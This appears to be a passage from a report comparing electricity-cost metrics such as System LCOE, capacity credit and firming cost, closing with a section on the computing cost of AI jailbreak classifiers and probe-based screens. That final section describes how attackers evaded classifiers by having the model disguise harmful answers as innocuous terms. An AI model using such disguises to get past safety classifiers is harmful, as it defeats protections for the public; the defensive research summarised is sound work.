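|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0% | Gas | €55 | €55.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 GW | 17% | Hard coal | €40 | €47.50 | 0.84 |
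| 40 GW | 33% | Lignite | €30 | €42.50 | 0.71 |
| 55 GW | 46% | Nuclear | €10 | €32.50 | 0.31 |

Every turbine has the same levelized cost, but the revenue from each MWh falls from €55 to €10 as the number of turbines grows. Early turbines lose revenue along with late ones, which is why researchers call the effect cannibalization.

The fall in value is smaller on real grids because they can trade with their neighbours and use reservoirs behind dams to hold back water in windy hours and release it in calm ones. Some of the coal plants would also close after a few years of low prices, which would make electricity more expensive in calm hours. In *Why wind is not coal*, Hirth and colleagues reviewed the published estimates and found that at a wind share of 30–40%, a MWh of wind power can be worth 20–50% less than the average MWh that consumers use. At low shares, wind and solar power can be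 worth more than the average, especially solar, because its output is better timed.

### The three parts of integration cost

Hirth, Ueckerdt and Edenhofer express this loss of value as a cost in *Integration Costs Revisited*. They define a technology's integration cost as the average price of the electricity consumers use minus the average price the technology earns. Adding it to levelized cost gives "System LCOE", one of several corrected metrics. Every technology has an integration cost under this definition, and it is negative for a plant that produces mostly when electricity is expensive. The three authors split the cost into three parts and estimate each from a review of more than 100 studies, about half of which had usable figures.

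Balancing cost comes from forecast errors. Wind farms usually sell their output a day ahead. If the wind is stronger than expected, all the farms in a region have a surplus at once and must sell it cheaply, and if it is weaker, they must all buy electricity at short notice. Nearly every estimate of this cost is below €6 per MWh, even where wind supplies 40% of the electricity.

Grid cost arises because the windiest sites are often far from cities, and power lines are expensive and lose some of the electricity they carry. Evidence on the size of this cost is limited, but most estimates are below €10 per MWh.

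Profile cost arises because wind and solar plants produce too much in some hours and too little in others, which would happen even with perfect forecasts and unlimited power lines. Hirth and colleagues put this cost at €15–25 per MWh for a wind share of 30–40%, about two thirds of a total integration cost of €25–35. These estimates assume an average electricity price of €70. As wind's share rises, profile cost grows almost ten times as fast as balancing cost.

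Most of the profile cost comes from other plants standing idle. Hirth and colleagues illustrate this with a rough calculation that scales up Germany's 2010 wind and solar output until it meets 40% of demand. The other plants then generate 40% less electricity, which saves a great deal of fuel, but the grid still needs 72 GW of them, down from 80 GW, because some evenings are both dark and calm. Their average use falls from 70% of capacity to 47%. If each kilowatt of capacity costs €200 a year to finance, the capital cost of their electricity rises from €33 to €49 per MWh. The extra wear from starting and stopping plants more often gets much more attention in public debate, but it costs only about €3 per MWh of wind and solar output.

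Fürstenwerth, Pescia and Litz (2015) are less sure that idle plants are the largest cost. Their report for the German think tank Agora Energiewende, *The Integration Costs of Wind and Solar Power*, puts grid and balancing costs together at €5–13 per MWh for a Germany with 50% wind and solar power. It estimates the cost of using other plants less at −€6 to +€13 per MWh. The negative figure assumes a high carbon price, which makes running lignite plants less often a benefit. For offshore wind, the connection to shore alone costs about €30 per MWh, so grid costs are clearly the largest part of the integration cost.

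The two sets of figures measure slightly different things. Fürstenwerth and colleagues average the cost over all wind and solar output, while Hirth and colleagues estimate the cost of one more MWh, which is higher than the average when the cost rises with output. Experts also disagree about who should bear the cost. Fürstenwerth and colleagues point out that any new plant takes business from existing ones, as happens in every market. The owner of an old coal plant loses revenue, while customers may pay less. Some experts therefore object to charging the owner's loss to the new wind farm.

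Hirth and colleagues accept part of this objection. They write that integration costs arise from the interaction between wind power and the rest of the system, so wind does not strictly cause them. The same turbines cost more to integrate on a grid full of inflexible plants that were expensive to build. Profile costs are also about 50% higher in models that keep the existing plants than in models that let the mix of plants adapt. Profile costs are probably the largest part of integration costs for onshore wind when it supplies a large share of electricity, but any estimate of them applies to a particular grid at a particular time.

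### Solar power's falling price

Measured prices show the effect most clearly for solar power, since the sun rises on every panel in a region at nearly the same time. In California and Germany, each additional percentage point of solar's market share took about four points off its value relative to the average price, according to Ueckerdt and Hirth (2021), in *System Integration Costs*. Their figures for German onshore wind show a slower decline, from a value factor of 0.96 in 2001 to 0.86 in 2018. (The prices they print beside these factors imply a smaller fall, from 0.98 to 0.93.)

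More recent figures are worse for solar. *Pricing and Semi-static Hedging of Green Pay-as-produced Power Purchase Agreements* (2026) gives solar value factors of 0.96 in 2022, 0.75 in 2023, 0.60 in 2024 and 0.51 in 2025. Wind's factor rose from 0.68 to 0.81 over the same period, so the effect varies among renewable technologies. Solar's factor can be even lower in a single quarter. S&P Global reports that German solar plants earned an average of €22.94 per MWh in the second quarter of 2025, when the market average was €69.76.

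German electricity prices now often fall below zero, so producers pay buyers to take their power. Fraunhofer ISE, a solar research institute, found that such hours became more common in the first half of 2026. Solar plants could avoid these prices by switching off, but most don't. *Do wind and solar curtail at negative electricity prices?* (2026) estimates that since 2022, German wind farms have held back 57% of their potential output when the price was below −€100 per MWh, while solar plants have held back only 8%. A likely reason is that many solar owners receive a fixed payment per MWh whatever the market price. Some of the fall in solar's value may therefore come from subsidy rules that governments could change.

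### Did falling costs make up for it?

The relative value of solar power fell in California, which built a lot of solar capacity early. Berkeley Lab, an American government laboratory, compared the value of solar output with that of a plant running at full power all year. Californian solar was worth 40% more in 2012 and 31% less by 2019. In regions with little solar, its value did not decline relative to average prices, which supports the view that solar's own growth caused the decline in California.

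Glenk and Reichelstein (2022), in *The economic dynamics of competing power generation sources*, asked whether the cost of solar plants fell fast enough to make up for cannibalization, the drop in the price solar power earns as more of it is built. They subtracted levelized cost from levelized revenue (a plant's discounted lifetime revenue divided by its discounted lifetime output) and called the result the levelized profit margin. For solar plants built in California from 2012 to 2019, they found that falling costs far outweighed cannibalization. Combined-cycle gas plants in the state ran less often but earned higher prices when they ran, and their margins stayed negative throughout.

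However, the improvement brought solar only close to break-even, even with federal tax credits. Glenk and Reichelstein add in *Intermittent versus Dispatchable Power Sources*, a shorter account of the same research, that most of the wind, solar and gas plants built in the two states they studied, California and Texas, were not on track to make a profit. Berkeley Lab found that solar in California kept its competitive position but did not improve it, because the price of solar contracts fell at about the same pace as solar's value. Both studies found that cannibalization had not made solar a worse investment by 2019.

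That conclusion may not hold for later plants. Breakthrough Institute's *Quantifying Solar Value Deflation in California* describes solar's value and cost as both falling, and leaves open which will fall faster. Since 2021, however, Lazard's average cost for American solar has almost doubled. Glenk and Reichelstein also warn against assuming that the prices in a plant's first year will last, because solar plants built later can lower them further.

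### Capacity credit

A grid operator also must know whether it will have enough plants to meet demand on the worst evening of the year. A plant's capacity credit is the share of its capacity that the operator can count as firm. Operators often calculate it as effective load carrying capability (ELCC), which measures how much a plant contributes when the risk of a shortage is greatest. A 100 MW wind farm with a credit of 15% counts as 15 MW of firm capacity.

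The next plant's credit can be very different from the last one's. Suppose that demand is 100 GW at 5 p.m., 95 GW at 8 p.m., and lower at all other times. Solar plants produce 60% of their capacity at 5 p.m. and nothing at 8 p.m. The first 5 GW of solar reduces the remaining demand at 5 p.m. to 97 GW, so the grid needs 3 GW less of other plants, and the solar has a credit of 60%. The next 5 GW reduces the 5 p.m. demand to 94 GW, but the grid still needs 95 GW at 8 p.m., so this solar replaces only 2 GW of other plants and has a credit of 40%. Any further solar has a credit of zero, because it can't reduce the demand at 8 p.m. If the grid has 15 GW of solar, the average credit is 33%, which would badly mislead someone deciding whether to build more.

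Something like this has happened on the Texas grid. According to Lazard, renewable plants there produced so much during the usual peak that the riskiest period moved to hours when they produce less, and their credits fell. The table gives Lazard's 2026 figures for solar in six American regions, with and without a four-hour battery of half the solar plant's capacity. The last two columns give the cost of making up for the missing firm capacity, in dollars per MWh.

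| Region | Solar capacity as a share of peak demand | Solar's credit | Credit with storage | Firming cost, solar | Firming cost, solar with storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 2% | 12% | 45% | $37 | $23 |
| SPP (central plains) | 4% | 51% | 53% | $26 | $19 |
| PJM (New Jersey to Illinois) | 7% | 12% | 30% | $37 | $29 |
| MISO (Midwest to Louisiana) | 23% | 39% | 55% | $30 | $22 |
| ERCOT (Texas) | 47% | 17% | 53% | $62 | $35 |
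| California | 50% | 14% | 41% | $33 | $22 |

As expected, solar's credit is higher in SPP, where solar is scarce (51%), than in California, where it is plentiful (14%). But New York has hardly any solar, and its credit is only 12%. The timing of demand probably explains some of this, because even the first solar plant does little for a grid whose riskiest hours fall on winter evenings. The figures also differ in method and date. New York and PJM calculate the contribution of an additional plant, SPP's figures date from 2024, and California has replaced ELCC with a test of whether plants can meet demand in every hour of the worst day of each month. The differences between regions are therefore only rough evidence of how solar's growth affects its credit.

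### Lazard's firming cost

Lazard uses the credit to estimate what it would cost to back up a wind or solar plant:

Firming cost per MWh = [capacity × (1 − capacity credit) × net cost of new entry × 12] ÷ [capacity × capacity factor × 8,760]

The net cost of new entry is the monthly cost of a new firm plant, usually a gas turbine, less what that plant would earn by selling electricity. In MISO it is $6.49 per kW per month. One kilowatt of solar there has a capacity credit of 39%, so it needs 0.61 kW of firm capacity to back it up, which costs 0.61 × $6.49 × 12 = $47.51 a year. At a capacity factor of 18%, the kilowatt generates 1.577 MWh a year, so firming adds about $30 per MWh. This raises the cost of solar from $86 to $115 per MWh (Lazard's figures are rounded), which is still within Lazard's range for new combined-cycle gas plants.

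Lazard concludes that renewables remain "broadly cost-competitive" with such gas plants, but it adds no firming cost to the gas. Gas plants also fail when power is needed, and PJM gives combined-cycle plants a capacity credit of 78%, partly because many can break down together in winter. The omission makes little difference, though, because a gas plant spreads the charge over so much output. For one in PJM with a capacity factor of 60%, Lazard's formula gives a firming cost of less than $3 per MWh.

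A more serious problem is that the formula requires a kilowatt of solar to provide a whole kilowatt of firm capacity. In MISO, a kilowatt of solar generates as much electricity in a year as 0.3 kW of combined-cycle gas running at 60% of capacity. The grid operator counts the solar as 0.39 kW of firm capacity and would count the gas as about 0.26 kW. Solar therefore provides more firm capacity than gas for each MWh, yet Lazard adds $30 to solar's cost. In California, solar's capacity credit is much lower, and solar does provide less firm capacity than gas for each MWh.

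The cost of new entry also differs between regions for reasons unrelated to solar. Texas and California give solar similar credits, but the firming cost in Texas is nearly twice as high. The cost of new entry is $11.67 per kW a month in Texas and $7.34 in California. Lazard notes that the Texas figure does not subtract what a new plant would earn from selling electricity.

### Solar and storage

Adding a battery raises the credit of a Californian solar plant from 14% to 41%. California's method adds the separate credits of the solar plant and the battery, so the increase would be the same if the battery were in another town, and it doesn't show that the two technologies help each other. A kilowatt of solar counts as 0.14 kW, and the half-kilowatt battery, with a credit of 96%, counts as 0.48 kW. Together they provide 0.62 kW of firm capacity out of 1.5 kW, which is 41%. The battery also cuts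 the firming cost from $33 to $22 per MWh, but it raises the levelized cost by more, so the total rises from $92 to $115.

Solar and storage can nevertheless be complements, meaning that each is worth more when the other is present. On the grid described above, demand is 100 GW at 5 p.m. and 95 GW at 8 p.m. If each peak lasts one hour, batteries that can deliver 10 GW for one hour must split their energy between the two. They can lower both peaks to 92.5 GW, which reduces the need for other plants by 7.5 GW. Without batteries, 25 GW of solar reduces that need by only 5 GW, because the 8 p.m. peak remains. With both, solar lowers the 5 p.m. peak to 85 GW, and the batteries can use all their energy to lower the 8 p.m. peak to the same level. The total reduction is 15 GW, which is 2.5 GW more than the sum of the separate reductions. There is no correct way to divide that extra 2.5 GW between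 solar and batteries, and a developer would have the same difficulty dividing the credit between two AI safeguards that work better together.

Ueckerdt and Hirth present a much larger example, a model of India in 2040 that finds the cheapest share of solar power. With no batteries and no carbon price, that share is between zero and 20%, depending on the levelized cost of solar. Expected growth in air-conditioning, which uses most power when the sun is strong, raises the range to 10–23%. A carbon price of $50 a tonne raises it to 30–40%, and batteries at their 2020 cost of $188 per kilowatt-hour of storage raise it to 40–50%. If batteries cost half as much, the cheapest share is above 50%. The exact shares are somewhat uncertain because the model leaves out the limits of the transmission network, but the range of levelized costs for solar is the same in every case.

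## Can one corrected figure repair levelized cost?

Levelized cost leaves out what a plant's electricity is worth and what the plant costs the rest of the grid. Energy agencies and economists have tried to account for both by publishing a second figure beside levelized cost or by adding a correction to it.

### Setting value beside cost

EIA publishes a companion figure, the levelized avoided cost of electricity (LACE). It estimates what a new plant would earn per MWh by displacing the output of another plant. The ratio of the two figures shows whether the plant would pay for itself:

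LACE = (revenue from energy + revenue from capacity + revenue from reserves) ÷ output

Value-cost ratio = LACE ÷ LCOE

A plant earns capacity revenue for being available when supplies are short, and reserve revenue for standing ready to raise its output quickly. A plant with a revenue-to-cost ratio above one earns more than it costs.

The International Energy Agency uses a value-adjusted LCOE (VALCOE) instead. It compares each plant with the average of the whole system on three kinds of value, as Lund, Thellufsen and colleagues explain in *SLCOE* (2026):

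VALCOE = LCOE + (average energy value − plant's energy value) + (average capacity value − plant's capacity value) + (average flexibility value − plant's flexibility value)

The energy term comes from hourly wholesale prices, and the capacity term comes from the plant's capacity credit. The value of flexibility rises with the share of renewables, up to the full cost of financing a plant built to meet peak demand.

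Joskow's plants are a simple test because they earn money only from energy, so the other terms drop out. The average market price is $57.12. The last row shows the solar plant that costs $80 per MWh and produces only in peak hours.

| Plant | LCOE | Average price earned | Value-cost ratio | Value-adjusted LCOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatchable | $58.05 | $59.03 | 1.02 | $56.14 |
| Wind, all off-peak | $57.08 | $40.00 | 0.70 | $74.20 |
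| Wind, all peak | $57.08 | $90.00 | 1.58 | $24.20 |
| Solar, all peak | $80.00 | $90.00 | 1.13 | $47.12 |

Both repairs work here. They distinguish between the two wind plants and rank solar ahead of the dispatchable plant, even though solar has the highest levelized cost of the four. A value-adjusted cost below the average price of $57.12 means a profit, as does a ratio above one.

The ratio and the value-adjusted cost can still rank profitable plants differently. Suppose one plant costs $50 per MWh and earns $60, while another costs $200 and earns $220. The first has the higher ratio (1.20 against 1.10), but the second makes twice the profit per MWh and so has the lower value-adjusted cost. If the second is a gas turbine that runs for 100 hours a year, its total profit may be tiny. A planner can't work out from either figure how much of each plant to build.

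Both figures also require a forecast of prices over the plant's life. In EIA's scenario with scarce oil and gas, a new combined-cycle plant costs more to run but also earns more, because expensive gas raises the price of electricity. If the government repeals the 2024 limit on such plants' running hours, their cost and value per MWh both fall. The value falls because each plant's capacity payment is spread over more output and the plant has fewer spare hours to provide reserves. EIA claims only that the ratio gives a reasonable "first-order" comparison. The ratio omits, for example, what a utility might pay to avoid depending on one fuel.

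Lund and colleagues object that the value-adjusted LCOE cannot account for how fast a technology expands. Because of cannibalization, a correction based on today's prices may be right for the next solar park but badly wrong for a programme of a thousand.

### System LCOE

Ueckerdt, Hirth and colleagues (2013), in *System LCOE*, proposed a figure that changes as a technology grows. To add integration cost to levelized cost, they first had to measure it, which is difficult because wind power makes the other plants' total bill smaller. They burn less fuel, and this saving hides any extra cost that wind causes them. Ueckerdt and colleagues therefore compare the other plants' cost per MWh with and without wind:

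Integration cost = (C ÷ E − C₀ ÷ E₀) × E

System LCOE = LCOE + the rise in integration cost from one more MWh of wind

Here C is the yearly cost of everything on the grid, including power lines and storage, except the wind farms, and E is the demand that wind leaves for the other plants to meet. C₀ and E₀ are the same quantities on a grid without wind.

Suppose a country uses 100 million MWh a year, and wind power has a levelized cost of €45 per MWh.

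| Wind output (million MWh) | Cost of the rest of the system | Cost per MWh of the rest | Integration cost | Total cost, with wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | €7.0 billion | €70 | none | €7.00 billion |
| 20 | €6.0 billion | €75 | €0.4 billion | €6.90 billion |
| 30 | €5.6 billion | €80 | €0.7 billion | €6.95 billion |

The first 20 million MWh of wind add €400 million of integration cost, or €20 per MWh, so their System LCOE is €65. That is below the €70 average cost of the grid without wind, so adding them lowers the total cost. The next 10 million MWh add €300 million, or €30 per MWh, which makes their System LCOE €75, so adding them raises the total cost. Ueckerdt and colleagues prove that, in general, the total cost is lowest at the amount of wind where wind's System LCOE equals the average cost of a system without wind.

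The rule requires the cost of one more MWh. The average integration cost over all 30 million MWh is only €23 per MWh, and using it would put wind at €68 per MWh and make the last 10 million MWh look worthwhile.

Comparing wind's value with its cost gives the same answer. The last 10 million MWh of wind save €400 million elsewhere, so each MWh is worth €40 but costs €45. The integration cost of €30 is the difference between that €40 and the average of €70. System LCOE therefore contains the same information as a comparison of value with cost, but expresses it as a cost. Ueckerdt and colleagues chose this form because policymakers were already used to comparing costs.

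### How much depends on the rest of the grid

Ueckerdt and colleagues tried their method on a model with German demand and weather, five types of conventional plant and a carbon price of €20 a tonne. They set the levelized cost of wind at €60 per MWh. When wind supplied 40% of the electricity, one more MWh of wind cost another €60 to integrate, which doubled its total cost.

Two years later, a review of published estimates by three of the four authors put the integration cost at €25–35 for a wind share of 30–40%. One likely reason for the gap is that the 2013 model had no storage or trade with neighbouring countries, so any surplus was wasted. If a fifth of the output from new wind farms is wasted, each useful MWh costs a quarter more. The 2013 paper describes its estimate of profile cost, the largest part of the total, as an upper limit.

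Wind also costs more to integrate before the grid has had time to adapt. A wind farm may reduce the number of plants the grid needs, but this saves nothing on plants already paid for. Integration costs fall in the long run, as owners replace some nuclear and lignite plants with gas turbines, which cost less to keep idle. A minister would therefore need a different figure for the same wind farm when planning for the next five years than when planning for 2050.

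Lund and colleagues let the wider energy system adapt, not just the power sector. They write LCOE = f(technology) and SLCOE = f(technology, energy system), where SLCOE is their own system-based cost, and say that an SLCOE value means little unless the system is specified. They model Denmark hour by hour, once with today's electricity use and once as a climate-neutral society that uses 2.5 times as much. In the second case, car batteries, heat pumps and hydrogen plants can take power when the wind is strong, so wind and solar have a much lower system cost, and a combination of the two can cost much less than either alone. Lund and colleagues think that the 2013 results were "most likely exaggerated", partly because other plants' losses were counted as a cost of the new wind farm.

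They also find nuclear power substantially more expensive than renewables, but much of that difference is already in the levelized costs, before they add system costs. They take their levelized costs for 2050 from the International Energy Agency, which gives $110 per MWh for nuclear and $35 for both solar and offshore wind. Solar's system costs would have to exceed nuclear's by more than $75 per MWh for nuclear to be cheaper. The figures assume a discount rate of 8% for nuclear and 3–7% for renewables.

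### Compared with what?

An integration cost is an extra cost, so it must be measured against a benchmark plant that causes none. Ueckerdt and colleagues' model uses an imaginary plant that exactly follows demand and is located where the customers are. Many other studies use a plant with constant output. Ueckerdt and colleagues say that no single benchmark suits every model.

Suppose that a MWh from a plant that follows demand saves the grid €70, a MWh from a constant plant saves €64, and a MWh of wind saves €50. The integration cost of wind is then €20 per MWh if the benchmark is the plant that follows demand, and €14 if it is the constant plant. Nuclear power running at constant output has an integration cost of €6 against the first benchmark and none against the second.

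WindEurope, the European wind industry's association, made the choice of benchmark a central objection in 2018, calling it "discretionary". It also called the calculation of one technology's integration cost "virtually impossible". The association has an obvious interest in keeping integration costs from being attributed to wind, but it is right that the choice of benchmark affects the published figure.

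However, the choice of benchmark need not affect the decision to build. Depending on the benchmark, an investor using System LCOE compares wind's levelized cost plus €20 with €70, or the same cost plus €14 with €64. Either way, wind is worth building if its levelized cost is below €50, because the benchmark appears on both sides and cancels out. The benchmark matters when someone quotes the integration cost outside this comparison and claims that wind "really" costs €20 more than its developers say.

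Correcting the figures for only some plants also makes a comparison unfair, because every real plant falls short of the ideal. Nuclear plants worldwide produced about 79% of their possible output in 2024, according to Lund and colleagues, so they need back-up too. Ueckerdt and colleagues accept that conventional plants have integration costs but "suppose" that these are small, without calculating them. Lazard's firming cost has the same flaw because it applies only to renewables. The value-cost ratio and the value-adjusted LCOE are fairer in this respect because they apply one formula to every plant.

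### Costs with more than one cause

Suppose a new wind farm and a new factory in the same valley need a power line. A line for either one alone would cost €80 million, and a line for both would cost €100 million. Whichever comes first causes €80 million of the cost, and the other adds €20 million. Charging each €50 million may be fair, but fairness is the only argument for it, because no measurement of the line or the electricity in it could show that the wind farm caused half the cost.

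Real grids have many such lines. According to WindEurope, European grid operators do not publish reinforcement costs by technology because an asset that everyone uses is extremely difficult to assign to a single cause. Balancing costs are also hard to attribute. Germany used fewer balancing reserves as its wind and solar capacity grew, which WindEurope attributes to better market rules and operating practices. A simple before-and-after comparison would instead suggest that wind and solar make a grid easier to balance.

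The cost of one more MWh can be calculated without dividing shared costs among plants, but it can't be used to charge plants for those costs. In the earlier example, the last wind farms cost €30 per MWh to integrate. Charging that rate for all 30 million MWh would raise €900 million, but the total integration cost is only €700 million. The early wind farms added less to that total than the late ones only because they were built first.

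Adding up separate estimates of balancing, grid and profile costs can also give the wrong total. Ueckerdt and colleagues use this method and admit that it ignores how the costs interact, since no "supermodel" covers them all. Lund and colleagues cite a review by Heptonstall and Gross, who warn that the categories may overlap, in which case adding them counts some costs twice.

By 2021 two of the creators of System LCOE, Ueckerdt and Hirth, presented it with less confidence. In a seminar, they listed nine definitions of integration cost from the literature, including their own, and introduced System LCOE with the words "If 'you' insist on comparing with a single metric". They also warned against treating market prices as a measure of economic value. German wholesale prices don't reflect network bottlenecks, no market fully prices climate damage, and power markets are seldom in the long-run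 balance that the theory assumes. But they still taught the metric and considered it equivalent to comparing value and cost.

### Making a small mix meet all demand

Another group of metrics avoids integration cost by changing what the supplier has to deliver. The levelized full system cost of electricity is the cost per MWh if one technology, with storage, has to meet a market's entire demand. Grimm, Oechsle and Zöttl, in *LCOE of renewables are not a good indicator of future electricity costs*, allow a small mix instead. Their levelized cost of load coverage is:

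LCOLC = yearly cost of the cheapest permitted mix that meets demand in every hour ÷ yearly electricity supplied

Finding the cheapest mix requires a computer, while a levelized cost can be calculated by hand. The table gives the results, at 2021 costs, for a German customer who uses a constant one kilowatt.

| What the supplier may use | Solar (kW) | Wind (kW) | Battery (kWh) | Gas (kW) | Cost per MWh |
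|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar, with no need to match demand (LCOE) | 7.91 | – | – | – | €41 |
| Solar, batteries and gas | 1.68 | – | 0 | 1.00 | €65 |
| Wind, solar, batteries and gas | 1.55 | 0.33 | 0 | 1.00 | €65 |
| Wind, solar and batteries | 11.19 | 10.33 | 25.62 | – | €363 |
| Solar and batteries | 111.52 | – | 65.37 | – | €995 |

The levelized cost of solar is the same in every case, but the cost of a reliable supply ranges from €65 to €995, depending on what else the supplier may use. With batteries alone, the supplier has to build enough solar panels to get through the darkest weeks of winter, and wastes most of their output in summer. Grimm and colleagues say that nobody should plan a country's energy system this way. The €995 figure might interest the owner of a remote mine, but it has almost no bearing on what a national planner usually wants to know, which is whether to add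 some solar to a grid that already has other plants.

The figures for the more realistic mixes can also mislead. Grimm and colleagues use the gap between €41 and €65 to argue that cheap solar will not bring cheap electricity. But 1.68 kW of solar can supply at most 21% of this customer's electricity, so the €65 is mostly the cost of gas. The paper's inputs imply that gas alone would cost about €68, so adding solar makes the supply slightly cheaper, which comparing €65 with €41 doesn't show.

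The permitted mix matters just as much in the calculations for 2040. Wind, solar and batteries cost €235 per MWh without natural gas. If the supplier may also make hydrogen from surplus power, store it and burn it in calm weeks, the cost falls to €77. Natural gas alone would cost about €128, because the same inputs include a carbon price of €225 a tonne. Grimm and colleagues are probably right that a reliable supply will cost well above solar's levelized cost. But their figures leave out power grids and customers who can shift their demand, and the cost depends heavily on whether the hydrogen equipment becomes available.

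### The same method with different inputs

A better formula can still produce a wrong ranking if the data are bad. In May 2014 the economist Charles Frank published a working paper at the Brookings Institution that compared low-carbon plants by their value as well as their cost, much as Joskow had recommended. He concluded that wind and solar were the most expensive ways to cut carbon emissions and nuclear and gas plants were cheaper, and *The Economist* gave the paper a full page.

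Lovins (2014), in *Alternative Energies Debate—Sorry, Wrong Numbers*, kept Frank's method and replaced nine of the inputs. The ranking then became hydropower, gas, wind, solar and, last, nuclear. According to Lovins, Frank had assumed that wind and solar plants cost twice what American developers were paying and produced a third to a half less electricity than they did. Lovins also wrote that Frank had assumed gas plants produced twice as much as they did and new nuclear power cost half its market price.

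Lovins co-founded the Rocky Mountain Institute and had long advocated renewables, so his inputs deserve the same scrutiny as Frank's. The reversal still shows that the choice of data could decide the ranking even under a method that included value. Lovins then claimed that counting time of day and integration costs gives the same result as ordinary levelized cost, because integration often costs only a few dollars per MWh. That may have been reasonable for American grids in 2014, but it does not hold where wind or solar supplies a third of the electricity. He also complained that analysts charge wind and solar for their integration costs, while customers in general pay those of large thermal plants.

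### Modelling the whole system

The alternative is to calculate the cost of the whole grid instead of correcting the cost of each plant. A planner chooses a reliability standard and a forecast of demand, then uses a model to find the cheapest set of plants, lines and storage that meets both. Running the model again without one of the technologies shows how much that technology saves. The standard has to be the same in every run, because a grid can always look cheaper if it is allowed more blackouts. Lund and colleagues, for instance, require each system they compare for Denmark to have reserve capacity equal to 25% of peak demand, whether from gas plants or storage.

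WindEurope prefers this approach because it needs no benchmark technology and no division of shared costs. The Clean Air Task Force, which is much keener on nuclear power, also recommends it. In its 2025 report, Moraski and colleagues explain when levelized cost is enough, using four scenarios that are illustrations rather than model results.

| Scenario | What the grid needs | Is levelized cost enough? |
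|---|---|---|
| Little wind or solar, slow growth in demand | Cheaper energy | Perhaps, if it includes all relevant costs |
| Solar growing fast, enough plants for the peak | Flexibility | No, because it omits wasted output or the cost of storage |
| Older plants closing or peak demand growing | Firm capacity | No, because it ignores whether a plant can serve the peak |
| Decarbonizing the whole economy | All of these, plus many new power lines | No |

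In the first scenario, solar is worth building if its levelized cost is below the fuel cost of the gas plants it replaces at midday. In the third, the grid cannot meet evening demand. It needs both solar panels and batteries, because without the panels the batteries would have no surplus to store, and without the batteries nobody could use the panels' midday surplus. A planner can use a model of the whole system to find that both are worth building, without dividing the credit between them.

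Moraski and colleagues also cite modelling of a decarbonized grid by Baik and colleagues. With only renewables and storage, generation and transmission cost $129–150 per MWh. Adding "clean firm" plants, such as nuclear and geothermal, reduces this to $71–102, even though such plants often have higher levelized costs than wind and solar. In a model that minimizes total cost, an extra option can never raise the total, because the cheapest mix need not include it. The informative result is therefore the size of the saving, which depends on the assumed costs of nuclear plants, storage and new power lines.

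Whole-system modelling lacks much of what made levelized cost popular. The calculation for the solar plant at the start of this report needed five inputs, and a reader could check the answer in a minute. A system model needs hourly demand and weather data, a map of the network, and assumptions about every technology for decades ahead. Moraski and colleagues concede that such studies are complex, difficult to carry out and in need of careful review. They advise readers to check how finely a model divides time and territory, which uncertainties it tests, and how quickly it assumes companies can build power lines. Few journalists or legislators have the time or training to make these checks.

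A whole-system result is also harder to use in an argument. Some researchers divide a system's total yearly cost by the energy that customers use, which gives a single figure that includes storage, power lines and wasted output. But as Lund and colleagues point out, that figure doesn't show how much one technology contributes. Rerunning the model with more or less of the technology can recover its effect, but only for that grid. WindEurope admits that the results still "depend strongly" on the reference scenario, for example on whether the alternative to wind includes nuclear plants or coal with carbon capture. Modelling the whole system avoids dividing shared costs arbitrarily, but people with opposing interests can still argue about which systems to compare.

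## What figures exist for the cost of a single AI safeguard?

AI developers publish figures that are much simpler than a model of a whole electricity grid. Most give the cost of one safeguard on one model as a percentage of some baseline. The figures cover extra computing, refusals of harmless requests, lost capability, and staff time and delay, each with its own baseline.

### Computing cost

Anthropic has published detailed figures for classifiers that block jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful information out of a model despite its training. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) added an input classifier and an output classifier to its Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). Both were copies of a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, retrained to recognise information about chemical weapons. Together they raised the cost of inference, the computing a model needs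 to answer requests, by 23.7%.

Sharma and colleagues estimated that percentage from a random sample of requests to Claude.ai, applying a cost to each token (a word or part of a word) and assuming an efficient implementation.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, round the figure to about 25% and look for ways to avoid most of the extra computing. A separate classifier has to process the whole request, even though the main model is already doing so. In the process, the main model produces activations, which are long lists of numbers that represent the text. The researchers tried using a linear probe, which multiplies these numbers by a set of weights and adds the results to get a score for harmfulness. This takes almost no extra computing. They also tried retraining only the main model's last layer as a classifier, so that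 it could reuse the computation from all the earlier layers.

The researchers tested both methods on requests for help with biological weapons. The retrained layer did about as well as a separate classifier that adds 25% to computing, and the best probes did at least as well as one that adds 2%. The researchers estimate that the retrained layer adds 4.25% and the least demanding probes add 0.1%, but they call these figures illustrative because Anthropic keeps the design of its models secret. The attacks in the test were aimed at other classifiers, so the results don't show how well a probe would resist someone trying to fool it.

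### Sharing the cost between two classifiers

A cheap probe can also save money by deciding which requests an expensive classifier needs to read. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues calculate the cost of such a pair as follows:

Cost of the pair = cost of the screen + (share of traffic passed on × cost of the filter)

The table applies this to a filter that adds 25% when it reads everything and a screen that adds 0.1%.

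| Share of traffic passed to the filter | Screen | Filter | Total added to inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it, with no screen | – | 25% | 25% |
| 20% | 0.1% | 5% | 5.1% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 1.25% | 1.35% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.25% | 0.35% |

If the screen passes 5% of traffic to the filter, the pair costs 1.35%. Adding the filter to an existing screen costs 1.25%, but the filter alone costs 25%. Adding the screen to an existing filter therefore saves 23.65%, so by that measure the screen has a negative cost. The cost of each part depends on which one the developer installs first, and the total doesn't show how to divide the cost between them. The shared power line in the previous section had the same problem.

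The total also depends on the traffic. On a service for research chemists, a screen might send 40% of requests to the filter, and the same pair would then cost 10.1%. The saving adds a risk, because a harmful request that the screen misses never reaches the filter.

Anthropic has since built a pair of this kind. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four systems. The first has separate input and output classifiers, like the 2025 system. Attackers had learned to get around this design by having the model disguise its answers, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings", so the second system uses an "exchange" classifier, which reads each answer together with the request. The third puts a smaller classifier in front as a screen. The fourth uses a probe as the screen and combines its score with the filter's.

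| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found per 1,000 attack queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

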